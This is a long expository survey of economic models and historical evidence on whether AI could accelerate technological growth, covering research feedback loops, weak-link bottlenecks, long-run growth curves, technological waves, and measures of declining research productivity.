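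If research effort then stays at 64 times the old level, progress slows as it did in that example. The second decade brings only about 22 years of progress at the old pace, and the third about 13. To sustain a century of progress per decade, research effort would have to grow about twentyfold every ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is about the speed of the rise and doesn't cover when or at what height it levels off.

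These calculations treat technology as one thing, but progress in one field often helps another. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) model research as a network of fields and work out when the feedback between them sustains itself. The effects of automating research in one field can spread through the network. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency eventually leads to 0.8 doublings of hardware efficiency, and each doubling of hardware efficiency leads to 1.5 doublings of software efficiency. One software doubling then leads to 1.2 more after a full circuit, so growth speeds up. If each hardware doubling led to only 1.1 software doublings, a circuit would return 0.88 and the feedback would die away.

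Davidson and his co-authors also include an economic loop, in which AI raises output and output funds more AI. If the cost of building leading AI models kept rising at its recent rate, a single model would cost more than 1% of American output in 2028. Spending on AI can't outpace the economy for long, so this growth seems unlikely to last unless AI itself makes the economy larger.

Their work makes a large burst of growth more plausible than a model of a single field would suggest, since weak feedback loops in different fields can combine into a strong one. It gives a condition for acceleration but doesn't predict the height or date of any levelling-off. As a field neared its ceiling, each round of feedback would produce less progress, and the feedback would eventually fall below the level needed for acceleration.

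### The dispute over weak links

Economists disagree even about how much AI will raise productivity over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher by the first estimate and about 7% higher by the second. Many people in AI expect much larger gains.

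Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks models like Jones and Tonetti's explain the gap but won't persuade the optimists. He was responding to an earlier version of their paper, which put output in 2040 only 4% above its previous path. One of his objections is that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, whereas in the model every invention comes from the same general stock of ideas. If people were doing only the last 5% of tasks, those tasks would earn nearly all the income, so a machine that could do them would be extremely valuable. That is a strong incentive, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a solution. Hospitals and schools have long had good reasons to save labour, and much of their work is still hard to automate.

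Coey also objects that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. The formula for infinite automation partly addresses this, because it limits how much self-improvement could add. Even infinite productivity at cognitive work would raise output by 19% in the example above. But that calculation leaves out what the automated scientists would discover. If they designed robots that could wire a house, AI would have removed a weak link that it couldn't remove directly.

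Perhaps his most damaging objection is that AI may change the numbers that the model takes from historical data. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, φ could rise. In the calibration based on private business, φ would only have to rise from −2 to about −1.85 to push the feedback strength above 1, and no measurement of φ is nearly precise enough to tell those two values apart. With the feedback strength above 1, growth would still take a long time to speed up, but its eventual path would be completely different.

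Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that companies can accumulate. This may change less than it seems to, because Jones and Tonetti already allow for new ways of doing a task and treat them as better machines. To make a difference, the model would have to show digital workers becoming good at the tasks that currently need people. He also suggests that AI might make people better at the bottleneck tasks without replacing them. If AI tools helped carers and teachers improve by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, output in the case with permanent human tasks would double every 35 years instead of every 140. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

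Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of the model but expects automation much sooner. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of the paper. It attributes almost all of the disagreement to robots. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots that work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade, while Jones's slower scenario implies they won't arrive until the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show a recent change in what machines can learn.

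The blog's main evidence is that AI has been completing longer and longer tasks, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, and its author expects the same pattern in physical work. METR mostly measured software and other computer work, so its results support fast automation of cognitive tasks. But success at programming is weak evidence of how soon robots will be able to rewire an old building, which involves cramped spaces and surprises behind the walls.

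Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That isn't quite right, because with a low σ a shortage of energy or metals would be just as restrictive as a shortage of people. The underlying point is still a good one, because machines can build power stations and open mines, so shortages of energy and metals would probably be easier to relieve than a shortage of people, at least until growth neared physical limits.

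Jones takes a position between the two camps in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In the abstract of his working paper, he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and says it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. But he expects weak links to delay the large gains until machines can do the vast majority of tasks. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

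Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor, emphasises the modest early effects. It reports Jones's illustration that replacing all cognitive labour, counted here as 50% of inputs, would raise output by 19%. The formula gives the same figure for half the economy if σ is 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor attributes to the later version of the model. The match with the earlier 19% is a coincidence, because the smaller σ almost exactly offsets the larger share.

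Jones expects more from AI than the title of that summary might suggest. In his May slides, he concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly", and that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He gives self-driving cars as an example of the delay, since they were still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 robot car race. He also allows that AI may simply be the next great idea that keeps growth at 2% for a while longer, as electricity, engines and computers may have done when it would otherwise have fallen.

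Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner. Faster growth requires progress on nearly every task, but an attacker has to break only one essential link, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A catastrophe could therefore interrupt progress well before most of the gains arrive.

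## The historical record of technological waves and growth rates

Growth has sped up enormously over human history. Population is a usable proxy for technology over most of the record, because until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence and better technology mostly resulted in more people. World population grew by less than 0.001% a year before farming, about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and about 2% a year in the 1960s. Several economists have fitted curves to figures like these to find out whether growth speeds up smoothly or in steps, and what either pattern implies about the future.

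### More people and more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration with two assumptions. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and inventions spread, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Better technology then feeds more people, until the extra mouths bring income back down to subsistence. Together these imply that

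growth rate of population = k × population

where k is a constant. This is much faster than exponential growth, because doubling the population also doubles its growth rate.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 people, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster. The fitted line also passed almost exactly through zero, as the equation requires. Scholars guessed many of the early numbers and may have built the pattern into their guesses. Kremer replies that McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas is his main source for the years after 10,000 BC, seem to assume that population jumps after each major invention and then levels off, which would bias the data against his equation.

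He also compared regions that had no contact with each other. When the sea rose at the end of the last ice age, it cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. All four regions started with similar technology but had very different amounts of land, and so different numbers of people. By 1500 they ranked in order of size on both technology and population density, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in which animals people could tame. Still, this test doesn't depend on guesses about the population in 25,000 BC.

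The equation stopped working soon after 1960. That year, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 24 population estimates covering 2,000 years, and found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population stayed close to their curve until about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). By then population growth had been slowing for a quarter of a century, because people who became richer had fewer children. For today's eight billion people, Kremer's line gives growth of about 4% a year, but actual growth is about 1%. Kremer expected such a decline, and a more general version of his model allows for it. But the 2,000 years of data behind von Foerster's curve showed no sign of it, because until then more food had always meant more people.

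### Steps or a smooth curve

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides the same history into a few long phases of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. It uses a series for world output over two million years. Most of that series came from the economic historian Brad DeLong (1998), who started from Kremer's population figures, so Hanson's results are not independent of Kremer's.

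In a draft from May 2000, Hanson fitted the series in two ways. The simple fit adds the phases together as if they were separate economies. His preferred fit also lets an old phase help or compete with the new one, which makes a transition slower or more abrupt.

| Phase | Doubling time, preferred fit | Largest from | Doubling time, simple fit | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
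| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| (no clear name) | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson predicts the next phase by assuming that it will speed up growth as much as some earlier phase did. The preferred fit then gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The simple fit gives a doubling time between about two and a half weeks and four years, and a starting date of 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier phase the industrial one resembles. In the final version of the paper, Hanson concludes only that the record "weakly suggests" a new phase within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

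Twenty-six years later, the two fits can be checked against what happened. The preferred fit implies that world output would grow about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, and the simple fit implies about 4.6%. Output actually doubled, growing 3.7% a year. DeLong's series adds about 0.7 points a year for better and more varied goods, so a fair comparison is with 4.4%. The simple fit also did better in Hanson's own test, which used only data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while the preferred fit predicted 22-fold. The actual increase was 37-fold. The preferred fit, which produces the prediction that output will double every couple of weeks, was therefore less accurate in both comparisons.

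Even if output doubled only every two years in Hanson's next phase, and the phase lasted for 20 doublings, it would be over in 40 years. Hanson doesn't know how many faster phases could follow, but thinks it very likely that growth would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. His is the best-known argument from history for a further wave, and it implies a plateau soon afterwards.

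David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does without phases. In Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the basic equation is roughly

growth rate of output = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s is a constant, and δ allows for steady losses as knowledge is forgotten and equipment wears out. If B is zero, growth is steady on average. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman fitted this to output from 10,000 BC, when it was $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it was $74 trillion. He estimated B at 0.55, so a tenfold larger economy grows about three and a half times as fast.

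The random shocks let Roodman simulate thousands of alternative histories. In some, the economy takes off by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. When the simulations start from 2019, half the paths reach infinite output by 2047, and the chance that a path never does is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Other reasonable choices of data give median dates between 2041 and 2060, and fitting the same equation to population alone gives 2175. Roodman knows that infinite output is impossible, so he takes the result to mean that output might rise a great deal, most plausibly because of AI, or might crash. In a more detailed version without the random shocks, he added natural resources that the economy uses up, and output shot upwards and then fell to zero.

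In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) then tested how well the equation would have predicted output at each date from earlier data alone. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. All four points since 1990 were low relative to the simulations. If the equation were right, the errors would be scattered at random. These runs of errors in the same direction suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a break and that recent growth is slower and steadier than a smooth acceleration would produce.

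That gives some support to the view that growth rose in steps, but it doesn't settle the matter. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog where Karnofsky published his argument about atoms, also leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or changed to a new mode. The answer affects how many waves we count, because in Roodman's best-fitting curve farming and industry are only small variations in a single long rise. Roodman doesn't know whether most of the history of technology is behind us or ahead.

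### Waves every half-century

Other writers find shorter waves within the industrial era. In the 1920s, the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev studied prices, wages, interest rates and the output of coal and iron in several Western countries. After removing the long-term trend and smoothing what remained, he found two and a half cycles of roughly 50 years each since the 1780s. Joseph Schumpeter later attributed these cycles to clusters of inventions, first cotton and steam, then railways, then electricity, chemicals and cars.

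Smoothing is a risky way to look for cycles. Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's institute in Moscow, showed in 1927 that a moving average of random numbers produces waves that look like real cycles. Two and a half cycles are also weak evidence that a pattern will continue. If five coin tosses alternate between heads and tails, starting with heads, you have no good reason to expect tails next.

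Carlota Perez (2002), in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, dates waves from events instead of prices. For each one she picks a "big bang" that made the possibilities of a new technology visible to investors:

| Revolution | Event | Year | Gap since the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories and canals | Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | 1771 | – |
| Steam and railways | trial of the *Rocket* locomotive | 1829 | 58 years |
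| Steel and electricity | Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh | 1875 | 46 years |
| Oil and mass production | Ford's Model T | 1908 | 33 years |
| Computing and telecoms | Intel's first microprocessor | 1971 | 63 years |

In her account, a new technology first attracts speculative money, which ends in a crash, and then spreads through the whole economy. This explains why one revolution takes decades to play out, but not why there should always be another.

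Counting from 1971, the shortest gap between revolutions puts the next one in 2004 and the longest puts it in 2034, so almost any important technology of the early twenty-first century would have fitted. The average gap of 50 years gives 2021, but an AI wave that began about then would be weak evidence for the pattern because the range is so wide. The starting events are also a matter of judgement. If Perez had chosen the transistor (1947) over the microprocessor, the last gap would have been 39 years and the average 44. She argued in 2024 that AI belongs to the computing revolution that began in 1971, so by her count the sixth wave hasn't started.

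Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev recognise only three great "production revolutions" in history: the agrarian, the industrial and the cybernetic. They place both AI and biotechnology in the cybernetic revolution, which began in the 1950s with automation and computing. They expect its final phase to begin in the 2030s, probably in medicine, and to last until about the 2070s. During that phase, medicine, biotechnology, robotics, nanotechnology and AI would combine into systems that regulate themselves with little human help.

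*A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (2020) measures technological growth by how often history passes from one phase to the next. From 40,000 BC onwards, this rate rises along a smooth curve that becomes infinite in about 2018. The curve fits extremely well, but its data points are the dates of phases that the paper's three authors defined themselves, so the close fit partly reflects how they divided up history. They forecast a fresh acceleration during the last phase of the cybernetic revolution and a slowdown from the late twenty-first century into the twenty-second, rather than infinite growth. Of the wave theories, theirs most clearly predicts that progress will slow after AI and biotechnology.

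Perez treats AI systems as a late product of the fifth revolution, Grinin and his colleagues treat them as part of the third, and Suleyman and Bhaskar treat them as a new wave. Any forecast that adds a typical interval to the date of the last wave therefore depends on how its author counts waves.

### Inventions that could happen only once

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique, and that waves of similar size do not keep coming. Electricity, running water, sewers, the internal combustion engine, modern medicine and the telephone changed almost every part of American life, and many of those changes could happen only once. Women no longer had to carry tons of water into the house every year. Most of the population moved from farms to towns. Travel sped up from the pace of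 a horse to that of a jet, and has hardly sped up since the late 1950s.

Gordon estimates that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only 0.6% a year from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet raised growth to about 1% a year for a decade, after which it fell to 0.4%. He concludes that the digital revolution was real but smaller and shorter than the earlier technological revolution, because it mostly affected entertainment, communication and information, and left food, housing and transport much as they were.

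Growth can continue even though each invention happens only once. It continued after the wheel and the printing press, neither of which could be invented again. In 1870, someone could have correctly argued that steam's replacement of muscle could never be repeated, but this would have had no bearing on the changes electricity was about to bring.

The reply defeats the argument that growth must slow because past inventions are unrepeatable, but it doesn't address a better version of Gordon's point, which is that some benefits have a natural maximum. Jets cut the Atlantic crossing from about five days by liner to about eight hours, so even an instantaneous crossing would save only another eight hours. In 1880, about one American baby in five died before its first birthday. Well under one in a hundred does now, so no future invention can save as large a share of babies.

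Future inventions would therefore have to matter as much in some other way. Biotechnology might, since a treatment that slowed ageing would address a harm that the great inventions barely touched. Gordon's data can't rule that out, but they do show that half a century of slower growth can follow even a very large wave, and that the next general-purpose technology may not restore the earlier pace. His evidence comes from one rich country, however. World output has held up better than American productivity, partly because poorer countries have been adopting existing technology, which raises output without new invention. Whether research itself has become less productive is a separate question that needs direct measurement.

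### Why early data hide a ceiling

If technology as a whole follows an S-shaped curve, fitting the curve should in principle reveal its ceiling. The physicist Theodore Modis has spent decades fitting logistic curves to data such as car sales and the output of composers. In a 2002 paper, *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change*, he applied the method to all of history. He collected lists of the most important turning points since the Big Bang and grouped them into 28 milestones, ending with the internet and the decoding of the human genome. He assumed that every milestone was equally important, so shorter gaps meant faster change.

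Exponential and logistic curves both fitted the milestones well but led to opposite forecasts. On the exponential curve, the next milestones were due by about 2010 and 2015, with more soon after. On the logistic curve, which Modis preferred, change had already peaked, and the next milestone would not come until the 2030s.

How this forecast has fared depends on what counts as a milestone. No rapid series of changes on the scale of the internet had occurred by 2020, which favors the logistic curve. But 2012 brought both the breakthrough that made neural networks the dominant approach to AI and the demonstration that CRISPR could edit genes cheaply. If either counts as a milestone, it came about 20 years before the logistic curve's date and close to the exponential curve's. His list is also biased towards acceleration, because people remember more turning points from recent centuries than from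 the distant past.

Modis's difficulty is a general one, and the logistic formula explains it. Let E be the exponential curve that a logistic curve follows when it is still far below its ceiling C. The logistic value is then

x = E / (1 + E/C)

and the fraction by which it falls short of the exponential is

(E − x) / E = x / C

The percentage gap between the two curves equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is 5% below the exponential, and any measurement error larger than that will hide the gap. The growth rate has also fallen by 5%, for example from 3% a year to 2.85%, so it is no more informative. In practice, the gap is even harder to detect because analysts have to estimate E's growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate can eliminate the gap completely.

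The errors in historical data are much larger than 5%. Roodman uses uncertainty ranges of 1% for population in 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700 and 75% for the year 1, and interpolates linearly between them, which gives an error of about 13% for 1820. With data that uncertain, an observer could have missed a ceiling only eight times higher than world output at the time. Output has since grown about a hundredfold, so there was no such ceiling, but no one could have ruled it out from the 1820 figures.

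A quantity can also approach its ceiling quickly after seeming far from it. If it starts out doubling every ten years, it goes from 5% of its ceiling to 50% in about 42 years. If it starts out doubling every year, as some measures of computing have done, the same rise takes just over four years.

Logistic fits estimate a ceiling most reliably once growth has visibly slowed, when few people still need a forecast of the slowdown. Modis and Alain Debecker ran tens of thousands of fits on simulated data to test the accuracy of such estimates. Their rule of thumb was that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. With less of the curve, the estimates get much worse.

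Even a well-measured ceiling may apply to only one technology. Sailing ships, steam engines and vacuum tubes all levelled off and were then replaced by other technologies. A series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can add up to growth that looks exponential for centuries. Fitting the current curve is therefore not enough to forecast a plateau in technology as a whole, because that also requires knowing that no new curve is about to start.

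### From past waves to the next one

The simplest argument for further waves is that every wave so far has had a successor. Its strength depends on how many waves there have been. Laplace's rule of succession, one standard formula, gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that something will happen next time if it has happened on all n previous occasions and we know nothing else about it.

| Whose waves | Successors so far | Chance of another |
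|---|---|---|
| Hanson's phases | 2 | 75% |
| Perez's revolutions | 4 | 83% |
| 24 earlier general-purpose technologies | 24 | 96% |

The figures differ only because they measure different things. A new general-purpose technology can be far less important than farming, so the 96% is mostly a prediction that someone will invent something useful. There are about two relevant cases for a wave that changes human capabilities as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

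Even that number is open to dispute. Many archaeologists have argued for a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which would add a case. Hanson's model does not allow for it, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he welcomes research suggesting that the change was gradual.

The historical record also has a survivorship problem, because people who ask this question necessarily live in a civilisation where the earlier waves happened. When Roodman fitted his equation to data from one million BC and started the simulations from that date, about 98% of them never took off. He points out that the success of our own history would then be a selection effect, since nobody in the other 98% would be studying economic growth. When he started from 10,000 BC instead, with a fit to the later data alone, nearly every simulation took off. The estimate of how lucky we have been therefore depends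 heavily on the starting date, and the earliest figures are the least reliable. Real history also contains failures, such as Tasmania, whose population had no agricultural revolution of its own in the thousands of years it was cut off and so would not appear in a list of waves and their successors.

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues more modestly that, because growth has sped up greatly in the past and nobody fully understands why, it would be overconfident to rule out another acceleration. This seems right, but the argument applies equally to the AI wave itself, and an acceleration caused by AI would leave open whether anything comparable followed.

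The historical record is least helpful if AI takes over inventing, because people did the inventing in every wave from farming to computing, at roughly human speed. AI might make the remaining big inventions within a few years, combining what would have been several waves into one. It might equally invent important technologies that people would never have reached.

The nearest precedent for a change in the inventors themselves is the evolution of the human brain. Hanson includes it as an even earlier phase, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Once brains were large enough for toolmaking, the economy began to double every 224,000 years, about 150 times as fast, and farming and industry came later. The change in the brain made these further waves possible, but it is a single case and took hundreds of millions of years.

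## Measurements of how hard invention has become

Growth may have slowed since 1970 because people put less effort into research, or because the same effort achieves less. Economists can tell the two apart only by measuring both effort and results. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured both for computer chips, farming, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy. In nearly every case, research effort had risen sharply and each unit of effort produced much less growth than before.

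### Research productivity

Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of "effective researchers" working on it. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly skilled workers, because research also needs equipment and some researchers are more skilled than others. A company that spends $10 million a year on research when that wage is $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, even if it employs 60 people and spends the rest of the money on laboratories.

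The best-known case in this research is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a roughly constant rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in 1971. *A dearth of ideas* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

MIT Sloan reports the results for drugs and firms, and EdCentral gives the figure for the whole economy. Converted to the time research productivity takes to halve, they compare as follows:

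| | Measure of progress | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Individual firms | growth of revenue | 8 years |
| Computer chips | growth of transistor density | 10 years |
| American economy | growth of total factor productivity (TFP) | 13 years |
| New drugs | number approved | 20 years |

Cancer research is a partial exception. The years of life saved per published study fell only 1.2-fold from the 1970s, although the years saved per clinical trial fell 4.8-fold. Productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before declining. Research in a young field can get easier for a while, so a breakthrough that opened many new fields at once might raise research productivity for a time.

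These figures also give values for φ, the number in the idea production function that measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If twice as many researchers invent twice as much (λ = 1), then

yearly fall in research productivity = (1 − φ) × yearly growth of technology

For chips, research productivity fell 6.8% a year while chip density grew 35% a year. Since 6.8% = (1 − φ) × 35%, φ is about 0.8. For the whole economy, research productivity halved every 13 years, a fall of 5.3% a year, while technology grew by roughly 1.7% a year, so φ is about −2.1. If researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that λ is only 0.5, φ for the economy is closer to −0.6.

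By this measure, chips are one of the mildest cases of ideas getting harder to find, though they are the standard example. Each doubling of transistor density took only about 14% more effort than the last. In the economy as a whole, keeping growth constant while technology doubled would have taken about nine times the effort. Chip research needed so many more people because transistor density doubled more than 20 times.

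This evidence fits slowing progress but does not show a plateau. If research effort stopped growing today, with technology growing by 1.7% a year and φ at −2, the growth rate of technology would halve in about 20 years, again in the next 40, and again in the next 80. Technology would improve by about 26% during each of these periods and would never stop improving. With a plateau, each 1% of progress would reduce research productivity by more than the previous 1% did. An average over several decades can't show whether that has begun.

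### Percentages or equal steps

For the chip result, Bloom and colleagues measured the effort needed for a given *percentage* improvement, although EdCentral understandably describes the result as meaning that a new idea takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in 1970. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on the work, asks why percentage improvement should be the benchmark. A longer critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues appeared with a response from Bloom and his co-authors.

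Whether research productivity appears to rise or fall can depend on how progress is measured. Transistor density rose about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014. If progress means the number of transistors added to a chip each year, research productivity rose more than 150,000-fold, even after accounting for an 18-fold increase in researchers.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Each doubling added about as much performance as the one before, so doublings are a more sensible unit for chips than a fixed number of added transistors.

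The objection is even weaker in medicine, because the drug and cancer figures are counts of drugs and years of life, not percentages. Thorstad reports that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Regulators have demanded larger trials since the 1950s, so some of the decline may reflect stricter testing rather than a shortage of ideas.

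The choice of unit matters most for the whole economy. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that technology improves by the same amount each year (additive growth, dA/dt = b), like the battery in the earlier example, rather than by the same percentage (exponential growth, dA/dt = g·A).

If American TFP was 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase was 2.45% at first, but only 0.9% by 2019, when TFP had reached about 2.8. Philippon concludes that American productivity has not slowed down, and that it was a mistake to expect the yearly increases to get larger. Extending the trend from 1983 as a straight line would have forecast TFP in 2019 quite accurately, while extending it at a constant percentage would have given about 3.5.

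Incomes grow faster than TFP in his model because people also accumulate capital. Income per person rises by a larger amount each year, but its growth rate tends to zero. In the terms used here, that is slowing progress, although people living through it might not find it slow.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested the additive and exponential models of growth on American data from 1890 to 2022. It compared ten-year forecasts because a straight line and an exponential are almost identical over short periods. With growth of 2% a year and measurement errors of 1%, they take about ten years to separate. The test gave the additive model a 10% probability at the start. The evidence was inconclusive until the 1960s, but by the end of the data that probability was close to 100%. The data also favoured the additive model in most of the 23 countries examined, although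 Ireland was an exception and the separate results for China were ambiguous.

This is good evidence against constant exponential growth, but the test doesn't establish that the steps are exactly equal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reject a model in which the steps grow slightly. A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* points to a critique of Philippon's 2022 paper. According to the critique, exponentials do better over longer periods, and the straight line's recent success depends mostly on how the models treat random errors.

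Measuring growth in equal steps instead of percentages also doesn't eliminate the decline in research productivity. If productivity per researcher halved every 13 years between 1947 and 2019, it fell about 46-fold. TFP rose 2.8-fold over the same period, so counting in equal steps reduces that decline by a factor of only 2.8. Each equal step would still have required about 17 times as much research in 2019 as in 1947.

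Jones and colleagues reply that research budgets capture only a fraction of the effort that goes into innovation, and suggest that φ is close to zero. If φ is zero, equal steps mean either that total effort has hardly grown or that the extra researchers have added almost nothing. Total effort could have hardly grown if formal laboratories replaced a lot of unrecorded tinkering in workshops, but nobody has measured that tinkering.

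Philippon's model allows for further waves because the amount added to productivity each year sometimes changes. He finds such breaks between 1650 and 1700, around 1830 and around 1930, and links most of them to general-purpose technologies. In America, the yearly increase became about three and a half times larger after the 1930s. If AI raised it by the same factor today, productivity growth would jump from about 0.9% to 3% a year. Unless another break followed, growth would then fall back to 1.5% over the next 33 years, because each yearly increase would be a smaller share of total productivity.

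### Ideas that no longer produce growth

These economy-wide estimates all infer the number of ideas from growth. If companies have become worse at turning inventions into sales, growth will slow even if inventing is as easy as ever. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that ideas might just be harder to sell.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas directly, by counting patents. It finds that American firms now get more patents per unit of research than before. Firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster productivity growth, and that relationship has been fairly steady for four decades. The part of productivity growth that patents don't explain has declined.

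The weakness of this approach is that patents vary in how much invention they represent. If companies now split one invention into three patents, patents per researcher will rise even if the difficulty of research hasn't changed. But the link between patents and productivity has stayed steady, which makes such splitting less likely to be the whole explanation. If Fort and colleagues are right, part of the slowdown comes from markets and companies, and AI that only produced more inventions might not reverse it.

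### The dispute over disruptive research

Citations offer a way to ask whether the character of research has changed. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used an index that treats a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on:

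CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite only the given paper, B is the number that cite both it and its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite only the given paper, two cite both, and two cite only its references, the index is 0.4. The index ranges from −1 to 1.

"Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time" (2023) measures disruption with an index based on whether later work that cites a paper also cites that paper's sources. The average index for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field studied, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. If the index is accurate, a much larger research system now produces about as many breakthroughs as a small one used to, which would be a fairly mild form of slowing progress.

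*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Vincent Holst and colleagues, 2024) argues that faulty records cause most of the decline. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, no later paper can appear to cite its references, so B and R are both zero and the index is 1. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes old papers look far more disruptive than they were. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers without references, most of the decline disappeared.

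Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant without those papers, including in a regression their critics had designed to correct for the problem. The direction of the trend therefore looks more certain than its size. It is also unclear what the trend means, because papers now cite more references than they used to. A longer reference list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the index even if the research is just as original.

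### The burden of knowledge

Research can become harder because the easy discoveries are gone, or because researchers have more to learn before they can make the next one. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) called the second problem the burden of knowledge. Each generation starts from nothing and has to learn more than the last to reach the frontier. As one would expect, Jones found that inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

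Suppose that researchers who retire at 65 now start independent work at 30 instead of 25, which shortens their independent careers by an eighth. Suppose also that a typical project needs four specialists instead of two, which halves output per researcher. Together, these changes cut output per researcher by a factor of about 2.3. The fall in chip research was 18-fold, so longer training and larger teams probably aren't the only cause.

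AI could remove much of this burden. A company can train a model once and then run thousands of copies with the same knowledge, and a single model can combine chemistry, statistics and medicine without the need to coordinate specialists. The exceptions are skills that people have never written down, such as how to keep a difficult cell culture alive. In this example, removing the whole burden would make research about 2.3 times as productive. That is a one-off gain unless AI also stops the burden from growing again, in which case φ would rise and each later discovery would take less research effort than it otherwise would have.

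Thorstad accepts that AI systems are good at handling large stocks of knowledge, but he argues that this doesn't solve the other problem, which is that easy discoveries get made first. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't replenish the supply of easy discoveries, and faster research would reach the difficult ones sooner.

### Exhaustion after AI breakthroughs

The pond comparison attributes the difficulty to the supply of ideas, but researchers may also make invention harder by all working on the same problems. In a preprint, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They argue that each AI breakthrough draws researchers towards it and uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one would come.

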